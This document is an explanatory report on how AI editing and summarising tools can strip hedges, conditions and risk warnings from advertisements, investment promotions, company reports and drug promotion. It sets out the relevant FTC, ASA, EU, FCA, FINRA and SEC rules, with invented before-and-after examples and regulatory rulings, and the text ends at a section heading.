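# AI Rewriting of Regulated Communications, from Financial Promotions to Drug Claims

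## What regulated communications are and how AI comes to rewrite them

A regulated communication is a text whose content is subject to specific legal rules because people may rely on it when they buy, invest or take a medicine. The main kinds are advertisements, investment promotions, company reports and drug promotion. Compliance often depends on a few words, since a claim that is accurate with its conditions attached can be misleading without them. Firms now use language models (AI systems trained to produce text) to draft, shorten, translate and personalise this material. Search engines, inboxes and advertising platforms then run similar models on it. During this process, an edit that appears only to tidy the wording can change what the reader is told.

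### Four kinds of text

General advertising claims are the broadest kind and cover anything from shampoo to broadband. Shoppers can judge how a shampoo smells, but few can check whether a supplement eases joint pain. Sellers who exaggerate also take customers from those who don't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices such claims in the United States, and the Advertising Standards Authority does most of this work in Britain.

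Investment promotions add a delay, because the buyer of a fund finds out years later whether the claim was fair, and by then the money may be gone. UK law defines a financial promotion as an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, communicated in the course of business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is the main regulator. In the United States, FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees broker-dealers, defines a retail communication as a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days.

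Investors use company disclosures, such as annual reports and results announcements, to price shares, even though these documents aren't used to sell anything directly, and managers know far more about the business than its shareholders do. US listed companies file their reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The danger in drug promotion is physical harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for an indication, meaning a particular condition in particular patients. Patients often can't tell from experience whether a drug is working, let alone whether it will harm them in five years. Doctors also read drug promotions and base their prescribing partly on them.

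### The wording that limits a claim

A qualifier is any wording that limits a claim. Seven types come up again and again. All the examples here are invented.

| Type | With the qualifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "may improve sleep" | "improves sleep" |
| Condition | "4% interest if you make no withdrawals" | "4% interest" |
| Population | "prevents falls in women over 65" | "prevents falls" |
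| Time period | "no price rises until March 2027" | "no price rises" |
| Comparison | "40% less sugar than our original recipe" | "40% less sugar" |
| Risk warning | "Earn 9% a year. You could lose all your money." | "Earn 9% a year." |
| Attribution | "the best broadband, according to our own customers" | "the best broadband" |

A missing qualifier is hard to spot in the right-hand column because the text still reads well. Unlike deleting a verb, deleting a hedge leaves the sentence grammatical and makes it sound better.

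The types also overlap. "In a 12-week trial of 60 adults" gives a claim's time period, population and source, so cutting that phrase removes three limits. Hedges and populations appear within the sentence, where rewording can remove them, while a risk warning is usually a separate sentence near the end and disappears when somebody trims the text to length.

### From the evidence to the reader

A regulated claim begins with source evidence, such as a trial report or a set of audited returns. A writer drafts the copy, reviewers compare it with the evidence, and someone with authority signs it off. At a US broker-dealer this sign-off is called principal approval, and a qualified supervisor gives it before the firm uses a retail communication. At drug companies, medical, legal and regulatory staff review promotional material in a process called MLR review. The firm then publishes the text and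 later reuses it in leaflets, emails, sales scripts and social media posts. This process is based on the assumption that the wording won't change after approval.

Drafting is the obvious use for a language model. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) found that the share of AI-modified text in corporate press releases on two distribution services, PRWeb and PRNewswire, levelled off at around 15%. The false-positive rate was 2–3% on text from before the launch of ChatGPT. Use has probably grown since the paper appeared in February 2025.

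Newer figures on annual reports come from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees audit and company reporting. The FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting* summarises a survey from February to April 2026 in which 61% of respondents said they used generative AI to draft narrative sections and 57% to copyedit them. Only 103 people answered. Of the organisations, 39% reported current use and another 31% were running pilots, so the 61% presumably covers just those who use or pilot the tools. Interviewees described simpler tasks than "drafting" suggests, such as updating last year's text or describing a chart in words. Senior staff reported less AI drafting than junior staff did, and the FRC suspects that managers may not know how much of it happens.

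Somebody may ask a model to fix the grammar or smooth the tone of a text after it has been approved. People tend to regard such requests as harmless, and may not send the result back to the lawyers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows the danger. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, told to edit only the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits.

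Shortening a claim to fit a channel is a cruder form of rewriting. A headline in a Google search advertisement can hold at most 30 characters, and the phrase "in a 12-week trial of 60 adults" has 31. A person or model writing the headline has to leave out the trial details or move them to another line, which may not appear with the headline.

Drug marketers face a related problem when they work from reusable parts. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a March 2026 conference where Virginia Foley of the firm Compliance Forward described using generative AI for "atomic content", small self-contained messages that a team can reassemble for television, email or social media. Each message may be sound on its own, but a team could still use one that states a benefit without the one that states its condition.

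Plain-language rewriting replaces technical terms with everyday ones, which are often looser. "Contraindicated in severe renal impairment" is an instruction to doctors not to prescribe the drug to patients with that condition. The plain version, "Talk to your doctor if you have kidney problems", is friendlier and easier to read, but it omits the prohibition. Translation can have a similar effect even when no one is trying to simplify. German *kann* covers both "can" and "may", so when an English hedge is translated into German and then translated again, it can become a statement of what the product is able to do.

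Personalisation multiplies the number of texts. Google offers search advertisers a setting that writes extra headlines and descriptions from their landing page, existing advertisements and keywords. According to Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns*, the setting is on by default with the AI Max package, and a generated line runs only if Google predicts that it will perform better than the advertiser's own lines. Google says its models check the lines for accuracy against the landing page. Selecting lines by predicted performance can still favour those without qualifiers, since a headline that promises less may well attract fewer clicks.

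According to Google's *Text customization frequently asked questions*, a line is eligible to run as soon as the system has generated it, and the advertiser can view it in a report and remove it. An advertiser who relies on that report is reviewing the line after publication, whereas principal approval and MLR review assume that review comes first.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, takes a similar approach. Its Advantage+ suite decides who sees which version of an advertisement, according to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026). Newer tools, which Meta opened to selected advertisers first, generate new advertisements from what has worked for the business before and then test them, according to *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026). At the drug conference, Foley complained about the resulting workload, with more channels and more localised and personalised versions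 but regulatory budgets that aren't growing to match. Generative AI is also one of the reasons for the changes that FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to the rule on broker-dealers' communications with the public.

In the last stage, which the firm does not control, other companies' software rewrites the text on its way to the reader. The clearest cases come from news. Google Discover, a personalised feed on phones, put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on an article that reported the opposite, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO*. In a separate experiment, Google rewrote headlines in its search results. One writer's headline said that an AI tool for cheating "on everything" had been no help in cheating on anything. Google's version kept little more than the description of the tool, and heise online's *Google rewrites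 headlines in search results with AI* (2026) observed that this made a criticism sound like marketing. Google told Columbia Journalism Review that the search experiment was small and that it had no plans to roll the feature out, but AI-written headlines are standing policy in Discover.

CMSWire's *We've Lost Preview Text for Email. Are Subject Lines Next?* documents that Yahoo Mail has replaced the subject lines and preview text of some marketing emails with AI summaries. Gmail builds summary cards from users' messages, including promotions, according to Google's *Use summary cards in Gmail*. Phones also summarize notifications. Willison (2024), *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, includes a case in which Apple's notification summaries condensed a headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested", reporting an arrest that had not happened.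 News headlines aren't regulated communications in the sense used here, but advertisements and company announcements pass through similar software.

Investors also use AI themselves. In a survey of US institutional investors reported in the Center for Audit Quality's *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026), 68% said they made extensive or moderate use of AI in their research, and summarising management's commentary and risk analysis was among the main uses. Only 41% regularly used AI on the filings themselves. An investor's AI summary can therefore drop a hedge that survived drafting, review and approval.

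### Four invented pairs

The four pairs of texts below are invented, as are any companies and products in them. The second text in each pair is what a language model might plausibly return.

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Supplement advertisement | "These capsules may reduce joint stiffness, as seen in a 12-week trial of 60 adults." | "These capsules reduce joint stiffness." |
| (b) Fund promotion | "The fund returned 48% over the five years to December 2025. Past performance is no guide to future returns, and you may get back less than you invest." | "The fund returned 48%." |
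| (c) Company annual report | "We believe our practices comply with privacy law, though regulators may disagree." | "Our practices comply with privacy law." |
| (d) Diabetes drug promotion | "With diet and exercise, this drug lowers blood sugar in adults with type 2 diabetes. Do not take it if you have severe kidney disease." | "This drug lowers blood sugar in adults with type 2 diabetes." |

Ordinary requests could produce all of these. Asking for a punchier slogan could produce the supplement line, and asking for a phone notification could produce the fund line. Asking for a more concise annual report could produce (c), and (d) might be the top line of an email summary.

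The rewrites lose different kinds of information. In (b) the number is unchanged, but 48% over five years is about 8% a year, so a reader who takes it for last year's return overestimates the annual return nearly sixfold. The cut in (c) turns the company's opinion into a statement of fact and removes any mention of the people who might dispute it. The cuts in (d) remove the condition that diet and exercise accompany the drug. They also remove a contraindication, a circumstance in which a patient must not take the drug at all, and a patient with bad kidneys cannot tell from the rewrite that it is missing.

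Every word of the short versions also appears in the long ones, so a reviewer who checks only for invented content, the error people most associate with language models, would have no objection.

### Where style ends and meaning begins

A meaning-altering edit is a change of wording that would lead a reasonable reader to think the text claims something different. All four pairs clearly fit this definition. The rewording "These capsules may ease stiff joints, as seen in a 12-week trial of 60 adults" does not, because it makes the same claim as the original in different words.

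Many edits are harder to classify. Suppose the supplement advertisement said that the capsules "can" reduce stiffness. Some people think "can" means the same as "may", while others take it to mean that the effect is established and the only doubt is how widely it applies. The harm an edit does also depends on context. Dropping "over the five years" does little harm when a chart beside the sentence shows the dates, but it does much more once someone copies the sentence into a text message without the chart.

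Researchers who classify edits also have trouble separating those that change meaning from those that preserve it. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a common scheme that treats simplification, defined as removing redundancy or reducing complexity, as a change in meaning. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) has a category called clarity, for edits that make a text more formal, concise, readable and understandable, and classes these edits as preserving meaning. A request to make a paragraph shorter and simpler could fall under either category, so the choice of scheme would determine whether the edit counts as changing the meaning, which is the question a compliance officer most wants settled.

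The people applying the second scheme also found it difficult. Du and colleagues had three annotators label each of 4,018 edits to Wikipedia articles, news stories and research abstracts. Clarity was the most common label, at about 40%, but at least one annotator chose a different label for 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity edits. Expert linguists re-labelled the edits that had no majority, and agreement was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. About 60% of the disagreements over clarity matter less here because they were with coherence or style, which also count as preserving meaning. None of the texts were advertisements, whose writers have more reason to slant a claim.

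One abstract in that collection shows how an edit can change the limits of a claim without anybody flagging it. The abstract called its method language-independent, and the first edit, labelled a change of meaning, added that the method was currently "applied" for Brazilian Portuguese. A later edit, labelled coherence, replaced "applied" with "customized". This narrowed the claim, because a method customised for one language may need reworking before it suits another.

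Part of the difficulty is that these schemes classify edits by intention, which Lan and colleagues define as the editor's underlying goal. An edit with a purely stylistic goal can still change what the reader understands. If someone asks a model to make pair (c) more concise and gets back "Our practices comply with privacy law", the edit belongs under clarity because the goal was concision. But it tells investors that the company complies with the law, which the company never said.

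## Rules on evidence for advertising claims

Advertising regulators ask what a reasonable reader would take the finished text to claim, and whether the advertiser already held evidence for that claim. They therefore treat an accidental change of meaning the same as a deliberate one. American, British and EU rules all work roughly this way, but the EU and Britain also control the wording of health claims on food.

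### Reading the advertisement

The American test for deceptive advertising comes from a policy statement in which the FTC (1983) summarised its earlier cases. An advertisement is deceptive if it contains a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertisement misled anyone.

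The regulator first identifies the claims an advertisement makes. Express claims are stated directly, while implied claims are what a reasonable reader infers from the wording. The advertiser is equally responsible for both. The FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance* gives the example of an advertisement stating that 90% of cardiologists take a certain vitamin supplement. The express claim is about what cardiologists take, but the advertisement also implies that the supplement is good for the heart. A survey of cardiologists is not evidence of that benefit.

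An advertisement is judged as a whole, including its pictures and the product's name. What it conveys to its audience, which lawyers call its net impression, can be false even if each sentence is true. If reasonable readers would understand a text in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. An advertiser who writes that capsules "can" reduce stiffness therefore needs evidence for both the stronger and the weaker reading of "can".

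Advertisers aren't liable for every misreading of their claims. The FTC quotes an old decision under which a baker isn't liable just because "a few misguided souls" think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But under the 2022 guidance, a disclosure fails if even a "significant minority" of consumers still takes away the misleading claim.

Materiality is usually easy to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because companies don't usually pay to advertise things consumers don't care about. It also presumes that claims or omissions are material if they significantly involve health or safety, and usually if they concern cost or whether the product works. An edit that removes a stated limit on a health benefit will nearly always be material.

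Intent comes in only to the advertiser's disadvantage. If the advertiser meant readers to take a text in a certain way, the FTC presumes that reading to be reasonable. There is no matching credit for an advertiser who didn't mean it. A firm whose software deletes "in women over 65" has claimed that the product works for everyone, just as if a copywriter had cut the phrase to sell more of it. (Whether an agency or software company shares the liability is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

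### Evidence held in advance

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must hold for a claim before making it. The rule goes back to the FTC's 1972 decision in Pfizer, a case about a sunburn remedy. According to the law review note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the agency warned that a claim without a reasonable basis would be illegal whether or not it was true. The FTC (1984) later explained in a policy statement that anyone who makes an objective claim also implies that they have good grounds for it. If they have none, that implied claim is false even if the product works.

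The FTC decides how much evidence an advertising claim needs by weighing the Pfizer factors, which are the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of producing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. For a claim that a kettle boils in two minutes, a few timed tests might be enough. A claim about arthritis needs far more evidence, because buyers can't easily tell a real effect from a placebo effect and may put off a treatment that works.

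For health claims, the factors amount to a standard called "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Qualified experts must have carried out the research objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. There must also be enough good research to support the claim when all the other evidence on the subject is considered, so an advertiser can't cite only the one favourable trial out of three. According to the FTC guidance, the standard generally requires randomised controlled trials in humans. Customer testimonials are never enough, even if they are sincere.

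A different rule applies when an advertisement refers to its own evidence, as in "tests prove" or "studies show". The advertiser must then have at least the evidence that the words describe. The guidance discusses a sports drink advertised as containing a "clinically tested ingredient". Readers will assume that the test had a good result, so the company needs a test that did, even though the phrase literally means only that somebody tested the ingredient.

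If a firm publishes a claim without adequate evidence, finding more later doesn't undo the violation. The FTC may, at its discretion, consider the later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was adequate after all, or how broad an order should be. A compliance team usually collects evidence for the sentence it approved. If a model then changes what the sentence claims, the firm needs evidence for the new claim before the new version runs. That is hard to arrange with tools like Google's text customisation, which run new text without prior review.

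The FTC's substantiation standard still applies, though companies are contesting it. Kelley Drye's *Misguided*, by lawyers who advise advertisers, argues that the 2022 guidance pushes a standard meant for drugs onto products that aren't drugs. The guidance states that it lacks the force of law. Xlear, which sells a sinus product, went further and asked a federal court in Utah to declare that the FTC Act bans deceptive claims but not unsubstantiated ones. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*, report that the judge dismissed the suit as premature without ruling on that argument. They expect another company to raise it when defending itself against the FTC. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) still tells marketers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it, judged by what experts in the field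 would consider adequate.

None of these documents shows how often advertisers break the rule. The FTC settled or won rulings in more than 200 cases on health products between 1998 and 2022, but the agency chose which cases to pursue, so no one can calculate a violation rate from that figure.

### Lawsuits by competitors

American companies can also sue each other over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law that consumers can't use. The plaintiff has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, not just that the advertiser had no evidence for it. Courts generally presume that a literally false claim deceived people, but if the claim is true but misleading, the plaintiff usually needs a consumer survey to show that people were deceived.

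An advertising claim is easier to challenge if it says that tests prove it than if it doesn't mention tests. In Castrol v. Quaker State (1992), Quaker State had advertised that tests proved its motor oil gave better protection against engine wear. A federal appeals court held that Castrol needed to show only that the tests did not establish this. If Quaker State had called its oil better without citing tests, Castrol would have had to prove that it wasn't.

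### The supplement advertisement, before and after

The original sentence in pair (a) was "These capsules may reduce joint stiffness, as seen in a 12-week trial of 60 adults." The edited version was "These capsules reduce joint stiffness." The table lists what a reasonable reader would probably take each version to mean, and what support American law would require for it.

| Claim | Before | After | Evidence needed |
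|---|---|---|---|
| A 12-week trial of 60 adults found less stiffness | Stated | Absent | A trial that matches the description |
| The capsules caused the improvement in that trial | Implied | Absent | A control group, and a significant difference from it |
| The capsules on sale are like those in the trial | Implied | Absent | The same ingredients at a comparable dose |
| The capsules work for buyers in general | Arguably implied | Stated | Sound human trials on people like the buyers, consistent with other research |
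| The benefit continues beyond 12 weeks | Absent | Arguably implied | A longer trial, or a follow-up period |

The original wasn't especially safe, because the FTC guidance calls words like "may" inadequate. One of its examples is an advertisement citing "promising, preliminary" studies that a product "may be effective", and the guidance concludes that readers would probably miss how weak the evidence was. The trial details are more useful, since they show a reader that the evidence comes from 60 people over three months. If the trial had no control group, though, both versions would be hard to substantiate.

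The short version isn't automatically unlawful either. In one of the guidance's examples, a company advertised a supplement in a magazine for retired people as improving joint flexibility. The company had run a placebo-controlled trial on 100 people over 65, also for 12 weeks, with dramatic results. Several large independent trials in Europe agreed, and an outside expert had reviewed all of this research. FTC staff thought the evidence was probably sufficient. So a bare "reduces joint stiffness" can be legal with enough research behind it. With a single trial of 60 people, it probably isn't legal, while the longer sentence at least arguably is.

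Removing the qualifier broadens the claim and strengthens the FTC's case, but it makes a competitor's private lawsuit harder. The original refers to a trial, so a competitor could win by showing that the trial doesn't establish the benefit. The edited version mentions no trial, so the competitor would have to prove that the capsules don't work.

### Why a disclaimer may not cure a headline

If a marketing team uses the short version as the headline, putting the trial details at the foot of the page often won't correct it. The FTC reasoned in 1983 that accurate text may not fix a false headline because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline.

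The guidance is stricter about what counts as a proper disclosure, which should be difficult to miss and easy to understand. Online, a disclosure should be unavoidable, so it can't be placed behind a link. In an example about nasal strips for snoring, the advertiser has to make clear that the strips don't treat sleep apnoea, a dangerous condition that also causes snoring. Putting this in fine print at the bottom isn't enough, but putting the same words right beside the claim in type of the same size probably is.

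Vague disclaimers fail even when people read them. Suppose an advertisement for a supplement quotes a woman who lost 16 pounds, when people who took it in a good trial lost an average of four pounds more than those on a placebo. Readers won't learn from "results not typical" that they should expect to lose a quarter of what she did. They probably will if the advertisement gives the average results for the supplement and the placebo right next to the quotation. A disclosure also can't contradict the claim it accompanies. If no wording works, the advertiser has to change or drop the claim.

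### Britain and the European Union

The industry's Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes Britain's rules for non-broadcast advertising, the CAP Code, and the ASA enforces them. Marketers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish. They must not mislead by omitting significant limitations, presenting them unclearly or exaggerating what a product can do. The ASA judges the likely effect on consumers, "not the marketer's intentions". When space is limited, as in a 30-character headline, the ASA makes some allowance for omissions and considers whether the marketer gave the missing information by other means, but the headline still must not be false.

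The ASA also takes account of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 when it rules on misleading advertisements. In April 2025, the Act's consumer provisions replaced the regulations that had applied the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in Britain.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from 2005 and still governs advertising to consumers. Under it, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the facts are correct. In both cases, the practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Leaving out material information can also be misleading. Courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader provides none. They can also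 ban a practice without proof that the trader acted intentionally or negligently.

In CHS Tour Services (2013), an Austrian travel agency's brochure stated that certain hotels were available only through that agency on certain dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but broke the promise. The EU's Court of Justice held that the brochure could be an unfair practice even if the agency had been properly careful. An advertiser that trusted an AI edit in good faith would have, if anything, a weaker excuse than the agency, since it could have read the edited text.

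Since September 2026, amendments to the directive have also banned generic environmental claims, such as "eco-friendly", unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Shortening "bottle made from 80% recycled plastic" to "eco-friendly bottle" replaces a claim the firm can document with one it probably isn't allowed to make.

### Health claims with authorised wording

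EU Regulation 1924/2006 bans any health claim for food, drink or supplements that isn't on an official register, even if the advertiser has evidence for it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the science, and the register gives the wording of each claim and the conditions for using it. Great Britain has had its own register, on the same model, since January 2021.

Advertisers may depart from the authorised wording of a health claim only if the new version means the same to consumers. In *General Principles on Flexibility of Wording for Health Claims* (2012), experts from 17 European countries set out what this allows. In the authorised claim "X contributes to the normal function of the immune system", "supports" may replace "contributes to", but "stimulates" and "optimises" may not, because they make the claim stronger. The claim must also be about the nutrient rather than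 the product. An advertisement may say that the vitamin C in an orange drink contributes to normal immune function, but not that the drink itself does.

The word "normal" also has to stay. FSAI's *Wording of Health Claims*, from the Irish food regulator, warns against shortening "Calcium contributes to normal muscle function" to "Calcium contributes to muscle function". EFSA assessed the evidence on ordinary functioning, and without "normal" a reader may expect calcium to make muscles work better than ordinary. Nearly any editor, human or machine, would cut the word as padding.

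Changes to authorised wording must also help people understand the claim, which is different from making it more appealing, according to guidance on the ASA website. The guidance acknowledges that authorised wording "doesn't always make for great advertising copy". Replacing "docosahexaenoic acid" with "Omega 3" was acceptable because few shoppers know the chemical name. "Contributes to the maintenance of normal vision" is already clear, so there is less reason to change it. The test depends more on whether the original was hard to follow than on the advertiser's intent. A prompt for punchier copy asks a model to make the claim more appealing, when the rewording should make it easier to understand.

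The fullest worked example is a 2014 ruling on the website of Ribena, a blackcurrant drink then owned by GlaxoSmithKline. One internet user complained about four claims. The company replied that it had reworded authorised claims to make them more consumer-friendly, and the ASA went through the changes phrase by phrase:

| Authorised claim | Ribena's version | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A "contributes to the maintenance of normal vision" | "helps keep your vision in tip-top condition" | "Helps keep" was fine, but "tip-top" suggested the best possible vision |
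| Vitamin A "contributes to the normal function of the immune system" | "is important for ... immunity too" | Overstated the vitamin's role, dropped "normal", and suggested immunity to disease |
| Vitamin C "contributes to the normal function of the immune system" | "helps immunity" | "Helps" was fine, but "immunity" changed the meaning |
| Vitamin C "contributes to the protection of cells from oxidative stress" | "it's an antioxidant" | Did not convey the full meaning, and EFSA had rejected claims using the term |

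All four edits broke the code. The product contained enough of the vitamins, so GlaxoSmithKline lost only because of the wording. None of the edits seems outrageous, and they read much like what a language model returns when someone asks for a friendlier tone. The ruling explains the standard in detail, but it can't show how many other websites use similar phrases that nobody has complained about.

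An advertiser can break the rule even without changing a word of an authorised claim. According to CAP, the ASA ruled in 2015 against an advertisement with the authorised claim "Zinc contributes to normal fertility and reproduction", because "Fertility & Reproduction" was in large coloured type and the rest was much smaller. Pictures can sometimes supply a missing condition. A television advertisement for a sports drink used footage of hard exercise and clocks to show that its claim applied only to prolonged endurance exercise, but a poster of someone playing rugby did not make this clear. When a model adapts copy from one medium to another, the same words may not be enough.

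Whether a claim counts as a health claim also depends on its wording. In *Kollagen-Trinkampullen* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered six passages from a website selling a collagen drink. It allowed three, including one that promised "beautiful skin from within", because they concerned beauty and not health. It banned the other three, including a statement that placebo-controlled trials had shown significant improvements in skin moisture and elasticity. A claim that readers understand as being about both beauty and health still counts as a health claim, so a model that adds a little scientific detail to a beauty slogan could turn it into one.

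A recent British case combines several of these problems. The ASA examined a website, seen in September 2025, for a weight-loss supplement called GuLP-1. The product contained glucomannan, a fibre with an authorised claim: "Glucomannan in the context of an energy restricted diet contributes to weight loss." The site put that sentence in small print at the bottom of the product listing and promised "Stubborn weight gone" and "Stop your cravings" higher up. The company called these promises general descriptions, but the ASA ruled that they were specific health claims that didn't match the authorised wording and credited the whole product instead of the fibre. The product's name was also a health claim because it implied an effect on the hormone GLP-1.

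The ruling doesn't mention whether a person or a model wrote the copy, and knowing this would not have changed the outcome. A regulator that judges only what readers understand has little reason to record who drafted the text, so cases about AI-written claims are hard to count.

These rules are stricter on pair (a) than American ones. No authorised claim covers relief of joint stiffness. The nearest is probably "Vitamin C contributes to normal collagen formation for the normal function of cartilage", but it is about a vitamin, not about capsules or stiffness. Both versions would therefore be unlawful for a food supplement in Britain or the EU, however good the trial. A reviewer who noticed the edit and restored the trial details would have made the sentence more accurate, but it would still be unlawful.

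## Rules on financial promotions and company disclosures

Many investment promotions need approval from a qualified person before the public sees them, whereas advertisements for shampoo or supplements usually don't need anyone's prior approval. Editing an investment promotion after it has been approved can therefore be a problem even if the new wording is accurate. No regulator approves the wording of a company's annual report in advance, and American investors who sue for fraud over one have to prove that somebody knew it was misleading or was at least reckless.

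### Who may publish a promotion in Britain

Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires anyone who communicates a financial promotion in the course of business to be an authorised financial firm or to have one approve the promotion's content. Breaking this rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Some promotions are exempt, including some sent only to wealthy or experienced investors. Since February 2024, authorised firms have generally needed specific permission from the FCA to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses.

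What the firm approves is the content. Suppose a start-up gets approval for a web page offering its shares, then asks a language model to tighten the page for phone screens. Correcting a typo would presumably leave the approval intact. If the model drops a risk, though, the start-up is arguably publishing something that no authorised firm has approved. The approving firm can't forget about the page either, because it must withdraw its approval if it learns that the promotion no longer complies. (A later section covers who is liable for the altered version.)

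### Fair, clear and not misleading

Authorised firms can publish their own promotions without outside approval, but they must follow the FCA's rules on content. A promotion must be "fair, clear and not misleading" and give a balanced impression of benefits and risks. The same applies to comparisons, so a firm that compares a fund with a savings account must present the features of both fairly. "Our fund has beaten cash" might comply if the next sentence explains that cash savings don't fall when markets do, but an editor cutting for length could easily remove that sentence.

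Firms also must not disguise, diminish or obscure important information or warnings. The FCA's *Risk warnings for mainstream investments* explains that a firm can do this by discouraging people from considering a warning, or by presenting it so that they probably won't. A model asked for a more reassuring tone could break the rule without deleting the warning, for example by changing "You could lose all the money you invest" to "As with any investment, values can go up and down." The new sentence is still a true warning, but few readers would learn from it that they could lose everything they invested.

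Since July 2023, firms have also had to follow the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that require them to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. One of the Duty's four outcomes is consumer understanding, which means that customers should be likely to understand a firm's communications and that those communications should equip them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Firms must test their communications where appropriate, which is harder when the text is personalised. If a firm tests one page on 500 customers and a model then writes 40 variants, the firm has direct evidence about only one of the 41 versions.

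### Which warnings have set wording

For some high-risk products, the FCA dictates the warning. Promotions for crowdfunded shares and cryptoassets must carry a warning that begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest." The warning for peer-to-peer loans begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose money." Sellers of contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price movements, must state what percentage of their own retail accounts lose money. A friendlier paraphrase of the crypto warning breaks the rule even if it is accurate, whereas advertisers can reword the authorised health claims in the previous section if they keep the meaning.

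The FCA doesn't prescribe risk wording for mainstream investments such as ordinary funds, but many firms have apparently assumed that it does. It first published a page on such misunderstandings in December 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The page was meant to support a review of risk warnings by the Investment Association, the trade body for British fund managers. The review was published on 9 April 2026 with backing from the FCA and the Treasury.

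Promotions for mainstream investments don't have to use the phrase "capital at risk", put the warning in a separate block, or mention risks before benefits. Some firms thought otherwise, and some even concluded that the ban on diminishing warnings ruled out the word "but". Firms also don't need to repeat a generic warning on every page, and advertising that only promotes the brand needs no risk information. But each promotion must comply on its own, so one that hides the risk breaks the rules even if a warning appears elsewhere on the website.

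This gives editors more freedom than many compliance departments allow, but it makes promotions harder to check. A program that searches for "capital at risk" would reject lawful promotions that explain the risk in other words. It would also pass bad promotions that include the phrase, which consumers often don't read, according to the FCA's behavioural testing. The FCA prefers statements that explain a product's benefits and risks together, in context. Readers are less likely to skip a risk stated in the same sentence as the benefit, but a model is more likely to drop it when rewriting that sentence.

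### Broker-dealers and advisers in the United States

FINRA's Rule 2210 governs what American broker-dealers send to the public. *Response to Comments* (Savage, 2026), a letter to the SEC on FINRA's behalf, sets out the rule's main content standards. Communications must be fair and balanced and give readers a sound basis for evaluating the facts. The rule prohibits exaggerated or "promissory" statements. It also prohibits firms from omitting a material fact or "qualification" if the omission would make the communication misleading in context. Few regulations mention qualifiers so directly. A firm may move information to a footnote only if readers will still understand the communication.

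A qualified principal must approve most retail communications before use. The exceptions include posts in interactive online forums, which firms supervise in other ways, and material that neither makes a recommendation nor promotes a product or service. A firm can also skip its own approval if another firm has already filed the same communication with FINRA and received a favourable letter, as long as the firm reusing the text hasn't "materially altered" it. A broker who asks a model to shorten a fund company's filed brochure could lose this exception. Checking whether the changes are material would require a close comparison of the two versions, which takes much of the time the exception was meant to save. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* reports that FINRA has proposed letting firms decide which communications need advance approval, a proposal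 discussed in a later section.

FINRA's *Communications with the Public* lists failings found at firms, including mobile apps that did not disclose the risk of loss on certain options trades, and push notifications that made promissory claims or left out material information. The list gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common these failings are. Push notifications, like the hypothetical text in pair (b), have room for an investment return and little else.

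Investment advisers, who manage money or give advice for a fee, follow the SEC's Marketing Rule instead. They have had to comply with it since November 2022. It has seven general prohibitions, and an advertisement must not:

- contain an untrue statement of a material fact, or omit a fact needed to keep a statement from misleading
- state a material fact that the adviser has no reasonable basis to think it could substantiate if the SEC asked
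- include information likely to lead readers to a misleading conclusion about a material fact
- discuss benefits without fair and balanced treatment of the material risks
- refer to specific past investment advice in a way that isn't fair and balanced
- choose performance results or time periods unfairly
- be materially misleading in any other way.

An adviser can breach the ban on unfairly chosen time periods by picking a flattering period, and probably also by letting an AI model delete the dates. If an advertisement gives a return before fees, it must also give the return after fees, at least as prominently. The SEC proposed requiring a designated employee to approve each advertisement before use, but left this out of the final rule. Advisers therefore have no direct equivalent of principal approval, though they still need compliance procedures.

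### Where the ban on projections stands

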